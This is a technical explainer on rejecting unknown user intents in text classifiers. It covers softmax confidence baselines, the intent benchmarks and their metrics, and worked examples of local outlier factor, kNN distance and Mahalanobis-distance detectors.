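# Post-hoc outlier detectors for text classifiers: local outlier factor, Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian discriminant models for rejecting unknown intents

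## What is an unknown intent, and what does a post-hoc detector add to a classifier?

Intent detection is the task of working out what a user of a dialogue system wants. Developers choose a fixed list of intents, such as "lost card" and "failed top-up" for a banking assistant, collect example sentences for each one, and train a text classifier on them. The classifier then assigns every incoming sentence to one of the listed intents, even when a customer asks for a TV show or for a banking service that the assistant does not support. Such a request has an unknown intent, meaning one that is absent from the classifier's training labels. A post-hoc outlier detector is a rule that developers fit to the trained classifier so that the assistant can reject these sentences instead of mislabelling them.

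Researchers use several names for the same task. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) used "out-of-scope" in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) used "out-of-domain" in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) put all unknown intents into a single "open" class in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*. The general term in machine learning is out-of-distribution detection. However, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, reserve "out-of-domain" for requests on a remote topic, like the TV show, and call the unsupported banking service "in-domain but out-of-scope".

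### Why the classifier always picks a label

The last layer of an intent classifier computes one number per intent, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K known intents into probabilities:

p_y = exp(z_y) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's probabilities for the known intents always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The classifier answers with the most probable intent.

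That probability can be high even when the sentence fits nothing on the list, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If three intents have logits 4, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 94 percent. A sentence that matches none of the three might produce logits of −6, −9 and −10, which also give the first intent 94 percent. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, small gaps between them can have a large effect on the probabilities. With the other two logits at 1 and 0, raising the first from 2 to 4 raises its probability from 67 to 94 percent. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of the overconfidence they saw to this exponential growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91 percent.

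Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues found the same thing in banking. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on banking intents that included "bill balance" but left out "bill due". They then took a sentence asking what day a water bill had to be paid and blanked out the words the two intents share, such as "bill" and "pay". The classifier still assigned it to "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84.

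A wrong label of this kind matters because the assistant acts on it. In an example from Larson and colleagues, a personal-finance assistant mistakes an out-of-scope question for a supported one and gives an unrelated reply, when it should have rejected the question and given a fallback message. They consider the unrelated reply worse than a fallback, which at least prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do.

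### From sentence to rejection

A classifier with a post-hoc detector handles a sentence in four steps.

1. An encoder turns the sentence into a feature vector h. The encoder is usually a pretrained language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that the developers have trained further on the known intents. In the base versions of these models h has 768 numbers.
2. The classification layer computes the logits from h, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The most probable intent is the provisional label.
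3. The detector computes an outlier score d from h. Developers fit it beforehand on the feature vectors of the training sentences. The local outlier factor, for instance, compares how densely training points lie around h and around its neighbours, while the Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the data.
4. The system compares d with a threshold θ. If d is at least θ, it rejects the sentence. Otherwise it passes on the provisional label.

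*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) states the last step as a formal decision rule, which the other detectors also fit with a different d. The detector does not affect which known intent step 2 outputs. If the classifier confuses "failed top-up" with "reverted top-up", the detector can withhold the label but cannot correct it. Each sentence with a known intent that the detector rejects by mistake is an error that the classifier alone would not have made.

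A post-hoc method leaves the classifier's trained weights unchanged. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, also require that it need no extra out-of-distribution training data and no change to the model's architecture. *AP-OOD* (2026) separates these methods from training-time methods, which alter how the encoder learns, and from outlier exposure, which adds outside examples to the training. Many papers, however, pair a post-hoc detector with an encoder trained specially for it, so the detector is post-hoc but the system as a whole is not.

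A detector that needs no unknown examples is attractive because good ones are hard to get. Larson and colleagues wrote prompts to elicit out-of-scope queries from crowd workers, but only about 69 percent of the resulting queries were out of scope. Gangal and colleagues argue that the set of unknown examples would have to keep growing as the assistant gains users and intents, and that no limited set can cover the slang, rhetorical questions and mixed languages that real users produce.

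The alternative is to collect unknown sentences and train the classifier with one more class for them, as Larson and colleagues did with a 151st intent. Their BERT classifier caught 40.3 percent of unknown test queries after training on 100 unknown examples and 59.2 percent after training on 250. A threshold on BERT's top probability caught 52.3 percent without using any unknown examples in training.

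Larson and colleagues and Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues both chose their thresholds on a validation set that contained unknown sentences, which weakens the claim that post-hoc detectors need no unknown data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues include unknown intents only in the test data. *DROID* (2025), which combines two sentence encoders, also tunes its threshold on known intents alone. Results obtained with and without unknown validation data are not directly comparable, even for the same detector.

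### Two baselines built on confidence

The simplest outlier score needs no fitting at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the classifier's own maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the score is one minus that probability:

d = 1 − max p_y

They argued that the top probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself but still tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. They tested this on text by leaving some topics out of the training data. In a collection of newsgroup posts, a random familiar document had a higher top probability than a random unfamiliar one in 75 percent of pairs. In two collections of Reuters news stories, it did so in 92 and 95 percent. MSP has been the standard baseline since, although *DROID* calls it brittle and sensitive to calibration, meaning how well the probabilities match the classifier's actual accuracy.

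MSP still needs a cut-off, and a poor choice can make it useless. In *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, Lin and Xu (2019) rejected every sentence whose top probability fell below 0.5. When they trained on a quarter of the seven voice-assistant intents in SNIPS, about two, MSP scored 0.0 on the unknown sentences. The larger of two probabilities that add up to one is always at least 0.5, so the rule could never reject anything.

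DOC, short for Deep Open Classification, addresses the problem with a separate threshold for each class. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, first replaced the softmax with one sigmoid function per class. Each sigmoid gives a probability between 0 and 1 for its own class, independently of the others, so all of them can be low at once. The threshold for class i comes from the probabilities that the network gives to that class's own training examples. These pile up just below 1. Shu and colleagues treat them as the lower half of a normal distribution centred on 1, mirror them to create the upper half, and compute the standard deviation σ_i. The threshold is then

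t_i = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_i)

With σ_i = 0.05, for example, a sentence needs a probability of at least 0.85 to enter the class. With σ_i = 0.2, the formula gives 0.4, so the minimum of 0.5 applies instead. DOC rejects a sentence if its probability is below the threshold for every class.

The fitted thresholds helped most when few classes were known. On newsgroup posts with 5 of 20 topics in training, the average F1, a measure of correct labelling, was 82.3 with fitted thresholds and 75.9 with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. With 15 topics in training, the fitted thresholds lowered it from 87.4 to 86.2.

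DOC is not strictly post-hoc because it requires a new output layer, but its per-class thresholds can be applied post-hoc. Lin and Xu tested a version that kept the ordinary softmax and used only these thresholds. On SNIPS with a quarter of the intents known, it scored 72.8 on unknown sentences, against 72.5 for the original DOC and 0.0 for MSP with a threshold of 0.5. The gain over MSP in that experiment therefore came almost entirely from the thresholds rather than the sigmoids.

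### Test sets and the known-class ratio

Most research on unknown intents uses a handful of public data sets. Some include genuine unknown sentences, while for others researchers create them by hiding some of the classes.

| Data set | Classes | Sentences | Where the unknown examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 7 | 14,484 | Hidden classes |
| ATIS | 18 | 6,371 | Hidden classes |
| CLINC150 (also "OOS") | 150 | 22,500 known, 1,200 unknown | Collected from crowd workers; some papers also hide classes |
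| BANKING77 | 77 | 13,083 | Hidden classes |
| StackOverflow | 20 | 20,000 | Hidden classes |
| ROSTD | 12, or 3 after merging | 43,323 known, about 4,590 unknown | Written by annotators |

SNIPS comes from the makers of a voice assistant. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) describes a pool of more than 16,000 crowdsourced requests, and the usual benchmark split is a little smaller. Its intents are very different from one another, such as playing music and checking the weather. ATIS consists of requests to a flight-booking service, and its intents are closely related, such as "flight" and "flight number". BANKING77, from Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), is also confined to one domain, and some of its 77 intents partly overlap. For example, "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to a different class from a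 request for help finding the card. StackOverflow consists of titles of programming questions, drawn from 20 tags such as "excel" and "haskell" for *Self-Taught Convolutional Neural Networks for Short Text Clustering* (2017). The class to predict is the tag, which is an intent in a somewhat loose sense.

CLINC150 and ROSTD contain sentences with unknown intents that people wrote. For CLINC150, Larson and colleagues kept sentences that crowd workers wrote for one of the 150 intents but that fit none of them, and added answers to prompts on other topics. Examples include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". For ROSTD, Gangal and colleagues showed annotators examples of every existing intent and asked for sensible English sentences that fit none of them. Two other annotators then checked each sentence.

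Neither hidden classes nor collected sentences give a fully realistic sample of unknown intents. Larson and colleagues object that hidden classes form a few coherent groups quite unlike the rest, whereas real users' unsupported requests vary widely. Collected sentences can have too little to do with the assistant's domain. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues examined 100 of CLINC150's unknown sentences and found only 4 related to banking and none to credit cards, so almost all of them would be easy cases for a banking assistant.

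When researchers hide classes, they commonly select a random 25, 50 or 75 percent of all classes to keep as known, a share called the known-class ratio. They remove the other classes from the training and validation data but leave them in the test data, where they all count as one unknown class. Because the results depend on which classes are hidden, researchers repeat the procedure, typically ten times, and report the average. On BANKING77, a ratio of 25 percent leaves about 19 intents for training and 58 to reject.

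The repetition matters most for small sets. Podolskiy and colleagues report that results on SNIPS vary widely, which they trace to draws that separate two similar intents, such as searching for a film screening and searching for a creative work.

Papers use CLINC150 in two ways. Some train on all 150 intents and test against the collected unknown sentences. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who call the dataset OOS, also hide some of the intents during training. Their test set has 5,700 sentences, which matches the 4,500 test queries from the 150 intents plus all 1,200 collected unknown sentences, so their unknown class mixes queries from hidden intents with collected sentences. A CLINC150 score from one setup is therefore a poor guide to a score from the other.

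The sets remain in use. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) still evaluates on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS.

### How researchers score a detector

Four figures appear again and again. Two of them measure how well the outlier score separates known from unknown sentences.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown sentence gets a higher outlier score than a random known one. If three known sentences score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unknown sentence scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. With RoBERTa and plain MSP, Podolskiy and colleagues measured 95.3 percent on SNIPS with three quarters of the data known, 97.1 on CLINC150 and 99.3 on ROSTD. Gangal and colleagues had claimed that ROSTD is harder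 than tests with hidden classes. That may have been true for the smaller networks of 2019, but it is not true for a large pretrained encoder.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 percent, is the error rate on one group of sentences when the threshold is set to handle 95 percent of the other group correctly. In one version, the detector catches 95 percent of unknown sentences, and FPR95 is the share of known sentences it rejects. In the other, the detector accepts 95 percent of known sentences, and FPR95 is the share of unknown sentences it also accepts. The two versions can give very different results from the same scores. For an LSTM, an older type of network, with MSP on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues report 31.2 percent under the first and 50.7 percent under the second. Gangal and colleagues describe their FPR95 in words as the share of rejected sentences that are known, which is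 a third quantity.

The F1 figures, by contrast, judge the labels that come out after the system has applied its threshold. F1 combines precision, the share of sentences given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of deserving sentences that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Open F1 is the F1 score for the unknown class. If a test set contains 100 unknown sentences and the detector rejects 120 sentences, 80 of which are unknown, then precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80, and open F1 is 0.73.

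Known F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the known intents. Suppose "lost card" has 40 test sentences. The system labels 36 of them correctly, rejects the other 4, and also labels 14 unknown sentences "lost card". Precision is 36 out of 50 and recall is 36 out of 40, so the F1 for this intent is 0.80. If the only other known intent has an F1 of 0.90, known F1 is 0.85. A detector that rejects those 14 sentences raises known F1, even though it does not help the classifier tell known intents apart.

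Papers also average F1 over intents in different ways. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) computes F1 for each intent and takes the mean. The formula in Zhang, Xu and colleagues averages precision and recall over the intents, then computes F1 from the two averages. If one intent has precision 1 and recall 0.5, and another has precision 0.5 and recall 1, the first method gives 0.67 and the second gives 0.75.

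AUROC and FPR95 therefore measure only the score. FPR95 does use a threshold, but the evaluator sets it using the test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Open F1 and known F1 measure the score and the threshold together, and they also change with the share of unknown sentences in the test set. A detector can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. On SNIPS with three quarters of the intents known, Podolskiy and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 81.7 percent for an LSTM with MSP, while Lin and Xu, using a similar network and a threshold of 0.5, got an F1 of 8.3 percent on the unknown intents.

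## How does the local outlier factor score a sentence?

The local outlier factor (LOF) uses the feature vector h, one layer before the output probabilities that MSP and DOC use, and measures how crowded the training data are around h. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) proposed it in *LOF* as a way to find unusual records in databases and tried it on hockey and soccer players' statistics. Almost two decades later, Lin and Xu applied it to the features of an intent classifier.

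Breunig and colleagues considered data whose groups differ in density. In one of their examples, 400 points form a loose cluster, 100 form a tight one, and a stray point lies just outside the tight cluster. The stray point is closer to the tight cluster than points in the loose cluster are to one another. A rule that uses one fixed distance for the whole data set will either miss the stray point or also flag the loose cluster. Intents can also differ in density. Customers may ask for an exchange rate in much the same words every time but describe a failed payment in dozens of ways, so the feature vectors of the first intent will lie closer together than those of the second.

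### From distances to a ratio

LOF has one main parameter, k, the number of neighbours to consider. The calculation for a point p is as follows, where d(p, o) is the straight-line distance between p and another point o.

1. Find the k-distance of p, which is the distance from p to its k-th nearest training point. The training points within that distance are p's neighbours. There are k of them, or a few more if there are ties.
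2. Compute the reachability distance from p to each neighbour o. This is the ordinary distance, unless p lies so close to o that the k-distance of o is larger, in which case the k-distance of o replaces it:

   reach-dist(p, o) = max(k-distance(o), d(p, o))

3. Average the reachability distances over the neighbours and invert the result. This gives the local reachability density of p, which is high where points are close together:

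   lrd(p) = 1 / (mean of reach-dist(p, o) over the neighbours o)

4. Divide the neighbours' average density by p's own:

   LOF(p) = (mean of lrd(o) over the neighbours o) / lrd(p)

A LOF near 1 means that p's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', as expected for an ordinary member of a group. A LOF of 2 means that the neighbours' surroundings are, on average, twice as dense as p's. A LOF below 1 means that p is in a denser spot than its neighbours.

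Breunig and colleagues proved that LOF stays close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster if the reachability distances there are all similar, whether the cluster is tight or loose. They bounded the LOF of any other point p using two sets of reachability distances, those from p to its neighbours and those from the neighbours to their own neighbours. LOF is at least the smallest distance in the first set divided by the largest in the second, and at most the largest in the first divided by the smallest in the second. Both bounds are ratios, so doubling every distance in the data would not change them.

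### A worked example

Suppose each sentence is represented by a single number. Class A has training points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, class B has them at 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, and k is 2. The two test sentences are at 4 and 10.9.

| | Test point 4 | Test point 10.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest training points | 3 and 2 | 10.3 and 10.2 |
| Distances to them | 1 and 2 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Their k-distances | 2 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
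| Reachability distances | 2 and 2 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Local reachability density | 1 / 2 = 0.50 | 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 |
| Density of each neighbour | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 1 / 0.15 = 6.67 |
| LOF | 1.33 | 4.33 |

The point at 10.9 gets a higher score than the point at 4, even though it is 0.6 from its class and the other is 1 from its class, because LOF measures distance relative to the local spread. Neighbouring points in class A are 1 apart, so the point at 4 looks almost ordinary, but a gap of 0.6 is six times the normal spacing in class B. With a cut-off of 1.5, the detector would accept points up to 4.5 on the right of class A but only up to 10.45 on the right of class B.

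The reachability distance in step 2 smooths the density estimate, because it prevents a few unusually close neighbours from making a spot look very dense. A larger k smooths the estimate more. With the reachability distance, all eight training points in the example get a LOF of exactly 1. With ordinary distances, the training point at 3 would get 1.5, because it is at the edge of its class and has neighbours on only one side. The test point at 4 would get 1.25, so the detector would rate a training sentence as stranger than a test sentence outside the class.

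### The simpler relative: kNN distance

The kNN distance method uses the k-distance itself as the outlier score, without comparing densities. In the example, with k = 2, the point at 4 scores 2.0 and the point at 10.9 scores 0.7, the reverse of LOF's order. The example also shows the problem that led Breunig and colleagues to LOF. To reject the point at 10.9, the threshold on kNN distance must be no higher than 0.7, but the training points of class A have kNN distances of 1 or 2, so the same threshold would reject all of them.

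In practice this matters less when training has given the classes similar spreads. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, argued for kNN distance using image classifiers. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training vector. (The example uses unscaled numbers because scaling would turn every positive single number into 1.) On a network trained to pull images of the same class together, they compared kNN distance and LOF on identical features. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images, kNN distance accepted 11.1 percent of unknown images and LOF accepted 40.1 percent. The AUROC gap was much smaller, with 97.9 for kNN distance and 93.5 for LOF.

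On the larger ImageNet collection, leaving out the scaling step raised the share of unknown images accepted by about 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in vector length. Known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones, so two known images can be far apart merely because both vectors are long. Using the mean distance to the k nearest points instead of the distance to the k-th made little difference. These results are for images and don't establish how LOF and kNN distance rank on intents, which is a question for the benchmarks.

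### Fitting LOF to an intent classifier

The Python library scikit-learn implements LOF as *LocalOutlierFactor*, which has two modes. The default mode scores the data it was fitted on, which suits cleaning a data set. Intent detection needs the other mode, novelty detection. The developer fits LOF on the feature vectors of training sentences with known intents, and the detector then scores each new sentence against those vectors alone, so new sentences never become one another's neighbours. According to the documentation, developers should not score the training sentences in this mode, because each would count as its own nearest neighbour.

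LOF ignores class labels. The fitting function in scikit-learn accepts them only for consistency with the rest of the library. Because LOF pools the training sentences of all intents, its score does not reflect whether a sentence that the classifier labels "lost card" has only "failed top-up" sentences around it. If the local density around the sentence is similar to that around its neighbors, the LOF is near 1 and the sentence keeps its wrong label.

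Pooling also makes the score jump between classes. In the worked example, a point at 5.9 has its two nearest neighbours in class A and gets a LOF of 2.27. At 6.1, one of the two neighbours is the point at 10 in class B, whose high density raises the LOF to 12.83. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to explain LOF's decisions, describes such jumps as a general property of the score, because a small change in the input can change which points are nearest.

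#### Choosing k

Breunig and colleagues advise setting k, the number of neighbours, to at least 10. With fewer, some points in evenly spread data can have a LOF well above 1. Values from 10 to 20 worked well on most of their data sets, and scikit-learn's default is 20. A point's LOF can both rise and fall as k grows, so they suggest computing it for a range of k values and ranking points by their highest score.

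The right range of k depends on the size of the groups in the data. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the largest cluster kept a LOF near 1 for every k from 10 to 50. Points in the smallest were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, and points in the cluster of 35 began to look like outliers at k = 45. Sentences from a small but legitimate intent can therefore look like outliers once k is large enough that their nearest neighbours include sentences from other intents.

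A k that is too large can also hide real outliers. If k is 4 in the worked example, each training point has only three classmates, so its fourth neighbour, which sets its k-distance, lies in the other class, about 7 or more units away. The reachability distance then replaces all the short distances with these long ones, and both test points get a LOF of exactly 1.00. The default k of 20 therefore assumes at least 21 training sentences for each intent, which matters when examples are scarce.

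#### The default cut-off

The "contamination" setting in scikit-learn determines the cut-off. It is the share of the training data that the developer believes to be outliers. If the developer enters a number, which can be at most 0.5, the library places the cut-off so that this share of the training points falls beyond it. With 0.05 and 10,000 training sentences, about 500 would count as outliers. An intent classifier's training sentences all have known intents, so here the number is closer to the share of known sentences that the developer is willing to reject.

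By default, the library uses a cut-off of 1.5, which the documentation gives as −1.5 because it stores scores with a minus sign. Before version 0.22, the default was a contamination of 0.1, so the same code can reject different sentences under different versions.

The 1.5 cut-off has less support than its wide use suggests. According to the documentation, the default follows the original paper, and Amico and colleagues also credit that paper with recommending 1.5. But in the paper, Breunig and colleagues use the number only to choose which soccer players to discuss, the five in the German league with a LOF above 1.5. They never propose it as a general rule, and it would be a poor one because the spread of LOF values depends on the data. Setting the cut-off on held-out sentences is safer than relying on the default.

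### Memory and search

LOF has to store the feature vector of every training sentence. This takes little memory for intent data, since 10,000 vectors of 768 four-byte numbers take up about 31 megabytes. The detector can compute the k-distance and density of each training point once, during fitting, and store them. Scoring a new sentence then takes one nearest-neighbour search and a little arithmetic on the stored values.

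Searching for each point's nearest neighbours takes most of the computing time. Index structures, which let the computer skip most points, greatly sped up this search for Breunig and colleagues in 2 and 5 dimensions but lost their advantage in 10 and 20. In very high dimensions the computer has to compare each point with all the others, so the time to fit LOF grows with the square of the number of training points. Ten thousand sentences make about 50 million pairs, which is still manageable.

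A variant called Simplified LOF uses the inverse of the k-distance as the density, so it doesn't need reachability distances (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024, *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*). This removes one round of neighbour lookups. In the worked example, it gives 1.5 for the point at 4 and 5.25 for the point at 10.9, ranking the two points in the same order as full LOF.

For larger collections, developers can use approximate search, which finds most of the true neighbours much faster. Rajabinasab, Pakdaman and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, list several such techniques and note that combining approximate searches can improve detection. Developers can also keep fewer training points. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1 percent of the training vectors and lowered k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. The share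 of unknown images accepted rose only from 38.5 to 39.2 percent, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for plain MSP.

### Where density comparisons go wrong

LOF's strength in the worked example becomes a weakness when a class is very tight. Suppose the training points of class B lay at 10, 10.01, 10.02 and 10.03. The test point at 10.9 would be about as far from the class as before, but its LOF would rise from 4.33 to 58.3. In an intent data set, a class may be tight only because its writers reused a few phrasings, and a customer who makes the same request in different words would then look like an extreme outlier. Classifier training can have a similar effect because it tends to draw the sentences of each class together.

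Identical sentences produce identical feature vectors, so if a training sentence has at least k duplicates, all its reachability distances are 0 and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis but suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. Removing duplicate sentences before fitting has much the same effect.

#### Distances in high dimensions

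Detectors based on neighbours also face a problem with the number of dimensions. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives a short derivation for random vectors with m independent coordinates. The squared distance between two of them is a sum of m terms, one per coordinate. Let μ be the mean of such a term and σ its standard deviation. The average distance then grows roughly as √(mμ), while the standard deviation of the distance stays roughly constant at σ / (2√μ). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

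spread / average ≈ (σ / 2μ) × (1 / √m)

If the coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, the squared difference between two points in one coordinate has mean μ = 2 and standard deviation σ ≈ 2.83. In two dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance between points is about half the average distance. In 768 dimensions, the average distance is about 39 and the standard deviation about 1, or under 3 percent. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in 300 dimensions, where most pairs of points are about 25 apart and none are closer than 20. When distances are this similar, a little noise is enough to change which points are nearest.

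The crowding of distances especially undermines a fixed cut-off for LOF. LOF is built from ratios of average distances, so when all distances are similar, the ratios all lie near 1. If distances usually varied by about 3 percent, a sentence 20 percent farther from its neighbours than usual would stand out clearly, but its LOF would be only about 1.2 and the default cut-off of 1.5 would accept it. The true density would differ by a much larger factor than 1.2, because volume grows with the m-th power of distance in m dimensions. Even in ten dimensions, distances 20 percent longer mean a density about six times lower. Anderberg and colleagues point out that simplified LOF leaves the dimension out of its density estimate. Full LOF does the same, since it also inverts a plain distance.

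This problem is considerably milder for sentence features because they are not independent random numbers. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that learned vectors lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Anderberg and colleagues likewise attribute most of the difficulty to this lower "intrinsic" dimension, which can vary across the data. Their detector, which estimates the intrinsic dimension around each point, did significantly better overall than LOF, simplified LOF and kNN distance on more than 800 synthetic and real data sets. Its advantage tended to be greatest where the intrinsic dimension varied most.

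Neighbour-based scores are still useful on text. *TAD-Bench* (2025) tested detectors on language-model embeddings of spam, fake news and offensive messages, and found that nearest-neighbour methods, including kNN, were more robust than the others at their default settings. High dimensionality is therefore a weak reason to reject these scores, though it is a good reason to distrust a fixed cut-off.

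#### Unknown sentences that form a group

Unknown requests often come in bunches. If a bank's competitor launches a new kind of account, dozens of customers may ask the assistant about it in similar words. Suppose four such sentences lie at 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4 in the worked example. In novelty mode, each gets a LOF of 12.83 because the detector compares it only with the known training points. According to scikit-learn's user guide, unknown inputs can form a dense cluster in this mode, as long as they lie where the training data are sparse.

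If the four sentences get into the reference set, the nearest neighbours of each are among the other three, which lie in equally dense surroundings, so its LOF drops to exactly 1. Their kNN distances also fall, from 3.6–3.9 to 0.1–0.2. Such sentences can get into the reference set when a developer fits the detector on unlabelled chat logs, or runs LOF in its default mode over a batch of incoming sentences.

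Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this effect masking in *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers*. They describe it for networks of connected devices, where hijacked machines that behave alike make one another look normal. Such a group can also hide isolated outliers nearby by supplying them with neighbours. LOF can miss a tight group that lies far from everything else once the group has more than k members. With scikit-learn's default k of 20, 21 similar sentences in the reference set are enough.

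## How do Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian discriminant models score a sentence?

LOF has to keep every training vector, while a Gaussian model keeps only the average position of each intent in feature space and a description of how sentences scatter around it. Papers on intent detection call this detector either Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) or Mahalanobis distance. Both names refer to the same score, because GDA is the fitted model and the Mahalanobis distance is what remains of its log-density without the constants.

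Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) brought the method to neural classifiers for image recognition in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Xu, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, and Podolskiy and colleagues then applied it to intents.

### From a normal distribution to a distance

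A normal distribution over feature vectors has a mean vector μ at its centre and a covariance matrix Σ that describes its shape. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The detector fits one normal distribution per known intent, all with the same Σ.

1. For each intent c, average the feature vectors h_i of its N_c training sentences:

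   μ_c = (sum of h_i over the sentences of c) / N_c

2. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all N differences:

   Σ = (sum of (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ over all sentences) / N

3. Write down the log-density of a new vector h under class c, where m is the number of features:

   log p(h | c) = −½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − ½ log det Σ − (m/2) log 2π

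4. The last two terms are the same for every sentence and every class, so drop them. Multiply the rest by −2 so that a high score means an outlier, and take the nearest class:

   d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

   d(h) = the smallest d_c(h) over all known intents c

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the sentence to the nearest class mean. Most papers leave off the square root, which does not affect the ranking.

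The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread in its direction. Suppose that sentences of every intent vary a lot along one feature, with a variance of 4, and very little along another, with a variance of 0.04. A sentence one unit away from its class mean along the first feature scores 1 / 4 = 0.25. If it is one unit away along the second, it scores 1 / 0.04 = 25. The ordinary Euclidean distance treats both sentences alike. It is the special case in which Σ is the identity matrix, with every feature equally spread and uncorrelated with the others:

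d(h) = the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖² over all known intents c

Scoring needs no neighbour search, and the size of the stored means and matrix doesn't depend on the number of training sentences. For 150 intents and 768 features, they hold about 705,000 numbers in total, or under 3 megabytes.

Unlike LOF, the detector uses the class labels, but only during fitting. The nearest mean can belong to a different intent from the one the classifier chose, and the detector may then accept the sentence with the wrong label. A stricter version measures the distance only to the predicted class. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) compared the two versions on text classifiers in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* and found that the distance to the predicted class worked slightly better than the minimum distance.

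### One covariance for all classes, or one for each

In the two-class example, class A has training points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and class B has them at 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. The squared deviations from the class mean sum to 5 in class A and 0.05 in class B, so the shared variance is 5.05 / 8 = 0.631.

| | Test point 4 | Test point 10.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 1.5 | 10.15 |
| Squared distance to it | 6.25 | 0.5625 |
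| Score with the shared variance of 0.631 | 9.90 | 0.89 |
| Variance of the nearest class alone | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| Score with that class's own variance | 5.0 | 45.0 |

With a shared variance, the point at 4 gets a much higher outlier score than the point at 10.9, the reverse of LOF's order. The pooled variance is about half the true variance of class A and fifty times that of class B. The outermost training points of class A score 3.56, so a threshold that accepts all the training data accepts anything within 1.5 of either mean. For class B, that range is 8.65 to 11.65, although its own sentences lie between 10 and 10.3.

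With one variance per class, the outermost training points of both classes score 1.8, and a threshold of 2 rejects both test points. The test points now rank in the same order as under LOF. But step 4 above no longer holds as stated, because log det Σ differs between classes and can't be dropped as a constant. Keeping it changes the test points' scores to 5.2 and 40.6. The term lowers the score of tight classes, whose density has a higher peak.

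Sharing one covariance therefore assumes that the sentences of every intent scatter by the same amount in the same directions. The tight exchange-rate intent and the loose failed-payment intent from the discussion of LOF would violate this assumption, and unknown sentences near the exchange-rate intent would get scores that are too low.

Developers mostly accept a shared covariance matrix because they have too few sentences to fit separate ones. A covariance matrix for 768 features is invertible only if it is estimated from more than 768 sentences. CLINC150 has 100 training sentences for each of its 150 intents, which is too few for a full matrix per intent, but the pooled 15,000 are enough for a shared one. With only a handful of examples per intent, even the pooled matrix breaks down, as a later section discusses. A shared matrix is a reasonable choice for many narrow intents with a hundred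 or so examples each, particularly if training has given them similar spreads. Separate matrices make sense for a few broad classes with thousands of examples. Colombo and colleagues fitted their Mahalanobis baseline on the training texts of the predicted class alone, on tasks with between 2 and 20 classes.

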